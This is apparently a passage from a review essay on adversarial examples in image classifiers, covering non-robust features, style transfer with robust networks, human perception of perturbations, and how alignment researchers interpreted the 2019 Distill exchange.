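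Later findings are no simpler. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the model as well as the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compared three datasets and four networks. It found the largest changes in the finer parts of the low-frequency range, but could not completely separate the perturbation from the image.

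These studies describe which frequencies perturbations occupy. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether relying on particular frequencies makes a network robust. They used networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, which resist attacks better than ordinary networks. The more robust of these networks relied more on the lowest frequencies and on a middle band that matters for human object recognition. Reliance on the middle band had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

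Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to prefer those bands directly, by scrambling all the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the middle band made the networks less robust, despite the near-perfect correlation. Favouring the lowest frequencies made them only slightly more robust, even though it changed their frequency preferences far more than the brain recordings had. So high-frequency detail is one source of useful patterns that people miss, but teaching a network to avoid it removes little of its vulnerability.

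### Do the two kinds of failure go together?

The general principle and the 2019 paper make different predictions. Ilyas and colleagues did not need to predict anything about fog, because their features only have to be fragile under small, targeted changes. Their paper added two results that the general principle gives no particular reason to expect. A network could learn real classes from mislabelled adversarial examples, and attacks transferred best to the architectures that learned most from those examples.

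If the paper describes a special case of a wider failure, non-robust features should also tend to fail under ordinary shifts in the data. Mouton and colleagues tested this by applying blur, noise, compression and contrast changes to their medical images. Networks trained only on adversarial perturbations fell to slightly above chance on four of the five collections. Adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on the same four, with balanced accuracy of 45.8% against 24.9% on tissue slides and 60.9% against 27.7% on retinal scans. On the fifth collection, the pneumonia X-rays, even the perturbation-trained network still did well, perhaps because of leakage.

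*Natural Jammers* looks for the same weakness in unaltered photographs. On 2,140 of 50,000 ImageNet test images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right and a standard one was wrong. After high frequencies were removed from those images, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. The paper takes this as evidence that non-robust features had caused the errors. But the images were selected because the standard network got them wrong, so no change could lower its score. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the group and 873 others into it, so many of them may be borderline cases. Comparing two standard networks would show how much of the disagreement to expect without adversarial training.

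The medical results support the claim that adversarial examples are a special case of failure on unfamiliar data, but only for artificial damage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak guide to robustness on naturally different photographs. Only more diverse training data helped across several natural shifts. These findings support the call for broader tests, but they also limit what the fog result shows about natural shifts, because the fog was computer-generated.

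Backgrounds are a more serious problem for equating superficial features with non-robust ones. The water around a boat is a superficial clue, but it fills much of the picture and a tiny perturbation can't remove it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard models did.

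Suppose the boat and the water each add 1 to a score, and an attacker succeeds by lowering the score to zero.

- With an L2 budget, a model that uses only the boat fails at a budget of 1. A model that adds both clues starts at 2, and the attacker has to split the budget between them, so it fails only at about 1.41.
- With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change both clues by the full amount at once, so both models fail at 1 and the water gives no advantage.
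- If the water contributes +3, the combined model withstands an L-infinity budget of up to 2. But when the background points the wrong way, its score is 1 − 3 = −2, and it gets an unaltered photograph wrong.

This matches what Moayeri and colleagues proved for linear models. Training against L1 or L2 attacks increases reliance on superficial features, while training against L-infinity attacks does so only when those features are larger in scale than the real ones. L2 training also increased this reliance more than L-infinity training did on photographs.

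The trade-off isn't universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, showed that L-infinity perturbations can reduce reliance on a superficial feature if its link with the label is only moderately strong, or even if the link is very strong but the real feature is easier to learn. They used linear classifiers and artificial data. In a practical case, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports gains when models trained on recordings of individual birds were tested on passive recordings of whole soundscapes. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, but one has to know which features the shift will make unreliable, and small perturbations don't reveal that.

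## Why do robust networks produce better style transfer?

Reiichiro Nakano tested the 2019 hypothesis by examining images. Some image-editing methods change an image until a classifier's internal features reach chosen values. If those features respond to patterns that people can't see, the result may reach those values and still look wrong to a person.

He used neural style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, for example a street photograph in the style of an oil painting.

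### How style transfer works

Style transfer starts with a content picture, a style picture and a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each layer of the classifier produces a set of channels, and each channel maps how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. If F_ik is the response of channel i at position k, the method compares pictures in two ways:

- The content loss is the squared difference between the new picture's responses F and those of the content picture, usually at one layer.
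- The style loss is the squared difference between the two pictures' Gram matrices, added up over several layers. Each entry of a Gram matrix is G_ij = F_i1 F_j1 + F_i2 F_j2 + …, a sum over all positions.

A Gram entry is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. If one channel responds to yellow and another to short curved strokes, a large entry means that the painting has short, curved yellow strokes. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so it captures the painting's texture and colours without its layout. Gradient descent then changes the new picture's pixels to minimize a weighted sum of the two losses.

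Ilyas and colleagues had built their robust dataset in a similar way, by changing one picture until its representation matched another's.

For years it was unclear why style transfer worked well with VGG, a family of networks from 2014, but badly with ResNets, which are better classifiers. One early explanation was that other networks discard fine detail at the start. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) points out that AlexNet's first layer processes the picture in patches of 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, while VGG uses patches of 3 by 3 and moves one pixel at a time.

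### Swapping the weights

Nakano (2019) also suggested, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, that VGG picks up fewer non-robust features than other architectures, so a picture that matches its features looks right to people. In the MIT plot of transfer against learning, VGG was far behind the others.

The plot is weak evidence for this, because it measures only how well each architecture learns the features of a ResNet-50. VGG could have many non-robust features that a ResNet-50 doesn't share.

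In a more direct experiment, he ran the same style-transfer code with a standard ResNet-50 and with an adversarially trained one, which the MIT group had released with *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). The two networks differed only in their weights. The robust network's pictures were much better, and at first glance about as good as those from a VGG-19 he ran for comparison.

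Since the architecture stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the weights. But the evidence is a small set of pictures. Each network works best with different settings, so Nakano tried several for each picture and chose the best output by hand. This gave every network a fair chance, but he knew which network had made each picture, and no independent raters checked his choices.

The robust ResNet's pictures were also slightly noisier than VGG's and had visible artefacts, especially when the process started from random noise instead of the content picture. Nakano suspected that the cause was either the network's overlapping filters, which can leave a checkerboard pattern, or its pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps. He thought this problem was separate from the one adversarial training had fixed.

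Nakano also had to explain why ResNets can do style transfer without adversarial training. Mordvintsev and colleagues did this in 2018 by describing the picture as a sum of waves and by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling it before each pass through the network. Nakano suggested that these changes destroy non-robust features, forcing the method to use robust ones. Later evidence makes this less likely, because similar changes tried by Crawford and colleagues disabled most bugs but few ordinary PGD examples. The random changes in style transfer may therefore remove bugs more than useful non-robust features.

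Nakano doubted his own explanation of VGG. Some earlier papers had found VGG slightly more robust than ResNets, but AlexNet more robust still, and AlexNet was thought to be bad at style transfer. He concluded that adversarial training might be sufficient but not necessary for good style transfer, and might only hide the real reason other networks fail.

### Robust layers

Engstrom and colleagues replied with new experiments. The first removed the AlexNet objection by showing that style transfer did work with AlexNet when they used its early layers, though the pictures had checkerboard patterns.

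They then used different networks for the two losses. A standard ResNet worked well for the content loss as long as a suitable network computed the style loss. This may be weak evidence about content features in general. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) points out that the process usually starts from the content picture, which can make the content loss almost irrelevant.

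One difficulty remained. VGG and AlexNet are not much more robust than ResNets as classifiers, yet they are far better at style transfer. Since the style loss uses only some of a network's layers, Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of each layer f separately:

R(f) = (average over x₁ of the largest ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖) / (average over x₁ and x₂ of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖)

Here x₁ and x₂ are photographs, and x′ is any picture within a small distance of x₁. The numerator is how far an attack can move the layer's output, and the denominator is how far apart the outputs for two photographs usually are. A lower R(f) means a more robust layer. If an attack can move the output by 2 and the outputs for two photographs typically differ by 10, R(f) is 0.2. If the attack can move it by 15, R(f) is 1.5, and a tiny change to the picture can move the output more than replacing the picture with a different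 photograph typically would.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues also tried style transfer with one layer at a time. It worked with the early, robust layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later, fragile ones. With the robust ResNet, it worked even with the last layer, so depth alone can't explain the failures in the other two networks.

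This is better evidence than the original comparison because it tests a prediction within each network, although whether the pictures "work" was still judged by eye. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) took up the idea and found a similar resemblance in a different test. Attacks that distorted VGG's internal features transferred better to other networks than attacks on a standard ResNet's features did, and adversarial training improved transfer from the ResNet.

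But R(f) doesn't show why a layer is fragile. A layer that responds to a faint, useful texture can have the same score as one with an accidental sensitivity that predicts nothing. Style transfer has the same limitation, since it doesn't test whether a feature helps classify new photographs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Wang and colleagues started from a finding that is hard to explain with Nakano's hypothesis. A VGG network with random weights does style transfer about as well as a trained one, while a ResNet with random weights fails. Neither random network has learned any features from photographs, so non-robust features in the data can't explain the difference between them. The robustness of their layers still could, because a network's design might make its layers more or less sensitive even before training.

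Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the design at a time. The main one was the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output:

output = ReLU( R(input) + input )

A residual connection adds a block's input to R, the result the block computes, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. The input has usually been through a ReLU already, so it has no negative values. Whenever R is positive, a large input value grows larger, and this can happen again in every block. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights greatly improved its style transfer images. A few more changes made the network more like VGG, and putting the connections back undid all the gains.

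The shortcuts leave the deeper layers with a few very large responses and many small ones. Wang and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is high when responses are spread evenly and low when a few dominate. Low entropy harms style transfer because the style loss squares its errors. Suppose one Gram entry is 100 and fifty others are 1. A 10% error in the large entry adds 100 to the loss, while setting all fifty small entries to zero adds 50. The method therefore matches a few patterns and neglects most of the style.

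Their remedy was to pass the responses through a softmax, a function that here evens them out, before computing the losses. The network itself didn't change. They asked 30 online workers per comparison which of two pictures was closer to the style picture:

| First network | Second network | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | The same, smoothed | 17.0% | 83.0% |
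| Random ResNet-50 | The same, smoothed | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Trained VGG-19 | The same, smoothed | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Trained VGG-19 | Trained ResNet-50, smoothed | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The last row matters most because it shows that a ResNet with standard training and all its non-robust features intact beat VGG once its responses were smoother. Good style transfer therefore doesn't require removing those features, which confirms Nakano's suspicion that adversarial training is sufficient but not necessary.

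Residual connections can't be the whole explanation either, because adversarial training also helps networks without them. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, tested AlexNet on 7,500 pairs of content and style pictures. They used a different method, which adjusts the content picture's features to match the style and then uses a second network to turn them back into a picture. Adversarial training lowered the style loss from 1.694 to 1.186, slightly below the 1.223 of an established system based on VGG-19. It also preserved the content a little better, raising the similarity score from 0.226 to 0.259, though the VGG system scored 0.459.

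These numbers cover far more pictures than Nakano's test, but a VGG-19 computed the style loss, so they measure agreement with VGG, not people. Some of the gain may also come from the second network, because Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that robust features are generally easier to turn back into pictures.

Adversarial training might improve style transfer with ResNets partly by evening out the networks' responses. Measuring the entropy of those responses in Nakano's two ResNets would be a simple test.

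### Does VGG see more as people do?

Nakano's explanation of VGG implies that VGG's features make more sense to people than those of other networks. Later comparisons with human judgements give this little support.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, called Nakano's evidence for VGG anecdotal. They measured how well networks agreed with a large set of human judgements about which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original. An untrained network scored 64.3, and the best possible score was 73.9, because people disagree with one another. VGG scored 67.0, below both AlexNet (68.9) and an ordinary ResNet-50 (68.2). A ResNet-50 trained for only a few passes through the data scored 69.7.

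Kumar and colleagues also removed the residual connections from their ResNets. This raised the entropy, as Wang and colleagues had found, but didn't improve agreement with people's judgments of similarity. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels and the distortions were mostly low-level, so this doesn't contradict the style-transfer result. It does suggest that a network can be good for style transfer without matching those judgments.

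Texture is closer to what the style loss measures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 networks, including VGGs and ResNets, to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures of textures. People had sorted the pictures into 47 kinds, such as "striped" and "scaly". The researchers then grouped the pictures by the similarity of their matrices, and the best grouping recovered only about half of the information in the human labels.

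In a second study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Three vision transformers predicted the answers better than VGG-19. The comparison may not be entirely fair to VGG-19, because it was the only network of its type in the test and one of the four sets of textures had been made to match its own Gram matrices. Still, pleasing pictures are evidently weak evidence that a network perceives texture as people do.

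### Useful patterns or quirks?

The most careful test with people used a simpler method related to style transfer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network's responses at one layer matched its responses to a photograph. People then chose which of 16 kinds of object the resulting image showed. When the images were matched at late layers of standard networks, people did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise.

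Adversarial training made the pictures easier to recognise in every vision network tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. This supports Nakano's observation with experiments that each had about 20 participants and involved no selection by hand. But people failed to recognise many of the pictures from late layers.

Feather and colleagues found that among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not produce significantly more recognisable pictures (the correlation was 0.31). They also compared two modified AlexNets that resisted attacks equally well, and one produced much more recognisable pictures than the other. The better one smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them, which loses less information to distortion. The 2016 explanation of VGG's success also concerned how a network reduces the size of a picture.

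Feather and colleagues then tested each network's pictures on other networks. The pictures that people couldn't recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This doesn't fit well with the idea that useful non-robust features make the pictures look wrong. Networks tend to share such features, so other networks should have recognised pictures that contained them. Quirks of a single network are a better explanation.

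*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) offers similar evidence. When one picture had to match the late layers of several networks, it could look natural and recognisable even if none of the networks had been adversarially trained. Matching several networks leaves their shared non-robust features in place but makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one network. Style transfer relies more on early layers and on Gram matrices, so the same may not hold there. If it does, Nakano's pictures improved mainly because adversarial training had removed bugs, and they are little evidence of whether photographs contain useful patterns that people can't see.

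## Do models rely on features humans cannot perceive?

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that standard datasets contain "highly predictive yet imperceptible features" and that models learn to rely on them. That combines four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Support from the 2019 experiments |
|---|---|
| Photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse | Good: networks trained on shifted labels could classify new photographs |
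| A network can learn to classify from such patterns alone | Good for shifted labels, where the visible animal teaches the wrong answer; leakage may have helped with random labels |
| Networks with standard training depend on these patterns when they classify ordinary photographs | Indirect |
| People cannot perceive the patterns | None: the experiments had no human participants |

### Sensitivity and dependence

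A successful attack shows that a network is sensitive to some pattern, but not how often the network relies on that pattern to classify ordinary photographs correctly. An attack can even succeed through interference between overlapping features, when the photographs contain no hidden pattern.

A more direct test would remove the fragile patterns from test photographs and measure how much accuracy a standard network loses. Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon came close to this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They applied the MIT group's rebuilding procedure to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so each new picture matched the original only in the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 94.1% of the original photographs and 69.2% of the rebuilt ones when the adversarially trained network had learned to resist L2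 changes of 0.5.

The 25-point loss is only a rough measure of how much the network depends on fragile patterns. Some of the loss probably comes from the rebuilt pictures looking odd, and some fragile patterns may have survived the rebuilding. But the network still got more than two-thirds of the pictures right, so it had evidently learned a good deal besides fragile patterns. We learn less about this from adversarial training, which shows how well a network can do when training discourages fragile patterns, not how much a standard network uses them.

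### Learning from "meaningless" data

Engstrom and colleagues' second takeaway from the 2019 paper was that models may not need any information that people would call meaningful to do well on standard image datasets. Their "perfect example" was the control dataset, in which a picture labelled "frog" might look like a truck. A network trained on this dataset classified 87.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly, less than eight points below the usual figure.

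This claim is about what is enough for high accuracy, so it can be true even if ordinary networks use meaningful information. Its weak point is the word "meaningful", because even a slight trace of an ordinary frog in the control pictures would help to predict "frog". Goh tested the random-label and shifted-label datasets for such traces, but not this dataset. The shifted-label network is a better example despite its lower accuracy, and so are the networks that learned from high-frequency pictures that look plain grey.

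### Alien patterns or pieces of familiar ones?

Springer and colleagues asked whether fragile patterns are oddities of the dataset or are "entangled" with larger robust patterns, the way the texture of a dog's nose is tied to the nose itself. They suspected the second explanation.

They tested whether fragile and robust features are entangled by training networks on fragile features and testing them on the rebuilt photographs, where only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds were unconnected, rebuilding a photograph from its robust features shouldn't bring back the fragile ones, and the networks should fail. If they are entangled, as when a fragile nose texture comes with the nose, some fragile features should return and still predict the class.

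These are the results for CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last three columns differ in the size of the L2 change that the adversarially trained network had learned to resist.

| Training data | Original test photographs | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| Random-label dataset | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
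| Shifted-label dataset | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% |

The random-label network did about twice as well as guessing, but leaked robust features could explain that. The shifted-label network controls for leakage, and it barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. This small margin is slightly better evidence than it looks, because a network that had learned the visible content should score below 10%, as Goh's robust features did. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the shifted-label network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on pictures rebuilt from adversarially trained networks, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. But if dogs dominated this test set, as they did in the MIT group's Restricted ImageNet, 11.1% is the wrong baseline.

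So some fragile patterns seem to come with robust ones, but the table suggests that many don't. On the pictures in the 1/4 column, the random-label network kept only a third of its advantage over guessing, while the network trained on ordinary photographs kept about three-quarters. The experiment shows only that a network can use the surviving patterns. Noses and whiskers are illustrations, and a person might not recognise the actual patterns even at high contrast.

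Springer and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better when they came from a slightly robust network. Targeted attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 rarely made networks of other designs predict the chosen class. Attacks made on a ResNet-50 trained to resist L2 changes of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. The patterns that different networks share may therefore be slightly more robust than those easiest to exploit in one network. They could still be non-robust under the 2019 definition, since Ilyas and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large.

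Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) examined the features directly in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*. They added noise to each channel in a network's last convolutional layer and measured how much they could add before the network's predictions became less accurate. They called the channels that tolerated a lot of noise robust and the others non-robust. When they visualized the non-robust channels of attacked images, the results resembled the wrong class that the network had predicted.

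This is weaker support for familiar patterns than it seems, because most of their networks were adversarially trained, which tends to make features look more sensible. The division between channels is also questionable. One network scored 79.73% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with all its channels and 99.87% with only the robust ones. The procedure used each image's correct label to choose the channels, which probably explains the higher accuracy.

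*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features that people can identify. For example, Park and colleagues found faint bird heads in universal perturbations. But a perturbation can contain a recognisable bird and still fool the network mainly through something else, so finding the bird doesn't show what the network relied on.

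### Do the patterns help with other kinds of learning?

A feature that belongs to a real object should be useful to a network however the network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that non-robust features mostly are not. Besides training with labels, the researchers used three methods that don't need them: contrastive learning, masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They trained networks on pictures rebuilt from robust or non-robust features, fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on ordinary pictures. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the non-robust pictures gave 43% of the usual accuracy and the robust ones 79%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a diffusion model got 14% of its usual accuracy from the non-robust pictures and 86%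 from the robust ones. Training with labels gave 65% and 88%, respectively.

The paper compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network associates it with a class. The comparison fails on the point most important to the 2019 claim, because a backdoor mark doesn't occur in untouched photographs, and a network that has learned only the mark can't classify them. Networks trained with labels on the control dataset classify untouched photographs well, so the features they learned must occur in those photographs.

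That is the best reply to the paper, and the paper's own additional experiments make the contrast between learning methods less sharp. When the researchers extracted non-robust features from a masked-image model, a contrastive network used them almost as well as another masked-image model did, with 21.65% accuracy against 22.19%. They also found that whether attacks transferred between methods depended on how the attack was designed. An attack aimed at the usual contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's internal representation of a picture away from its starting point, lowered it to 33.20%, and a direct attack on classification lowered it to 0.78%.

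Still, a large difference remained in other cases. Non-robust features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning and 18.71% with supervised learning. The non-robust features a network learns therefore depend partly on its training objective. This is compatible with the 2019 claim, but it means that networks trained on the same dataset won't all learn the same ones.

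### Patterns, noise or artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that researchers were wrong to consider only real patterns and random noise. The features might instead be artefacts, which are repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch. A listener who doesn't know about the effect will draw the wrong conclusion about the horn, but one who does can use the change to work out the train's speed.

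Buckner's closest analogy was the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Whether to use it depends on the purpose. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats but would mislead someone measuring the voltage.

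A network's features might carry information in the same indirect way, or they might be real patterns that people aren't equipped to see. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in a bird's feathers that we miss. Buckner also speculated that AI systems are so good at predicting how proteins fold because they use complicated patterns, spread along the whole protein, that people can't grasp.

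High accuracy on new photographs can't show whether a feature is real or a useful artefact, since both predict the label. Buckner suggested studying the same data by many different methods and trusting a feature more if it keeps appearing. The MIT features do fairly well by that standard across architectures, but badly across kinds of training. Neither result is decisive. A feature that only some methods detect can still be real, as some colours in feathers are even though most human eyes don't register them. And the architectures in the MIT experiment all learned from labels, so they could share an artefact of that kind of training.

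### What people can see

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested human perception in eight experiments with 1,800 participants. They told most of them that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its answers. One picture was a golden blob that the network had called a bagel. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time over 48 such patterns. Choosing between the network's first and second answers, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", was harder, but for 71% of the pictures, most people still chose its first answer.

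Zhou and Firestone got similar results with distorted digits and with photographs that had a patch of noise in one corner. But almost all of these patterns were easy to see. They doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even with only two labels to choose from. They attributed this to the limits of eyesight and computer screens, and thought it was weak evidence about how people recognise objects.

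People can also agree with a network by guessing. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers. It reports that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. In five further experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

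In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used changes closer to those in the MIT experiments. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People's error rate was roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. However, the perturbation might have caused the extra errors just by covering up important parts of the animal.

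Their next three experiments avoided this problem. Each had nearly 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. The limit on each value ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. The pairs differed between experiments:

- One version strengthened the photograph's true class for the networks, and the other weakened it.
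- One version pushed the photograph towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- The two versions pushed the photograph towards two different wrong classes.

In all three experiments, people tended to choose the same version as the networks. The preference was small, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 5 percentage points in the first comparison and 5 to 7 in the others, and it grew with the size of the change. The last comparison is the most informative because both versions contained a real attack, one meant to make the animal look like a clock and the other like an elephant. People could not tell which was which from damage to the original animal alone.

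"Imperceptible" is too strong a word for at least some adversarial perturbations. People can pick up part of the information in them when an experiment forces a choice, although they give it little weight and may not be aware of it. The same perturbation may completely change a network's answer. The part that sways people may not be the part that a new network learns from. Using the same perturbations to test people and to train a new network would help to answer that.

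Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo produced much larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. They limited the changes to an L2 distance of 30 in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, where two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift each value by about 20 brightness steps. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their judgement of what they showed, but random changes of the same size had no effect. Adversarial training had evidently made the networks sensitive to changes that also matter to people. These changes are far larger than those in the MIT datasets, so the result is weak evidence of what people miss in the smaller ones.

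### Can an explanation be both faithful and clear?

Ilyas and colleagues argued that if a model uses patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation of its answers must include those patterns, so an explanation that people find clear will be incomplete. They warned that some methods in interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, hide features the model relies on by favouring explanations that look sensible. They proposed changing how the model learns instead, by building human priorities into its training.

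Their simple model with two bell-shaped clouds of points illustrates the argument. In the earlier example, the best classifier gives a weight of 1 to the coordinate in which the class averages differ most, and a weight of 40 to a second coordinate in which the averages differ less but the points vary very little. People often explain a classifier by showing its gradient, the direction of change that raises its score fastest. Here the gradient lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, at 83 degrees to the line between the two class centres. It looks like nonsense to a person who expects to see how the classes visibly differ, but it describes the classifier accurately.

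Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for small budgets, adversarial training makes the classifier treat each variance v as if it were

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. If λ is 4, the weights become about 0.69 and 0.36, and the angle falls to 22 degrees. The gradient now looks much more sensible, and it is still faithful, because the classifier itself has changed.

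The conclusion depends on the two claims for which the 2019 evidence is weakest: that standard networks often need the fragile patterns, and that people can't understand those patterns. If a standard network rarely needs them, a clear explanation that omits them will usually be close to the truth. People may also be able to understand a pattern they can't see. An explanation could magnify a faint whisker texture until it was visible and still be faithful. Magnification wouldn't help with a pattern unrelated to anything familiar, so how many of the patterns people could understand depends largely on how many are pieces of ordinary objects.

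### How alignment researchers read the exchange

Engstrom and colleagues described the focus of their work as "human-alignment", meaning whether models use the features that people would want them to use. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, were already arguing about adversarial examples for this reason. In August 2019, Rohin Shah made the full Distill exchange the highlight of a newsletter summarising research for the field.

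The background was a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, so that some inputs would look ordinary but produce badly wrong answers. He thought a powerful search could find those inputs and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

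The MIT paper's diagnosis differed from Yudkowsky's. According to the paper, training had succeeded at the task it was given, but that task left out something people cared about. Nakkiran's bugs are much closer to Yudkowsky's squiggles, so the exchange as a whole gave some support to both views.

Gaziv and colleagues' results make Christiano's position look more plausible for images, since adversarial training brought the networks' weaknesses closer to those of humans. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that adversarial training may only treat the symptoms and is hard to apply to the cases that worry alignment researchers most. Someone must specify which changes an attacker can make and supply the right answer for every altered input. With photographs, researchers can assume that a tiny change doesn't change the right answer. They have no comparable rule for judging whether an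 AI system's plan is good, especially if the system has searched through a vast number of unusual plans to find one that scores well.
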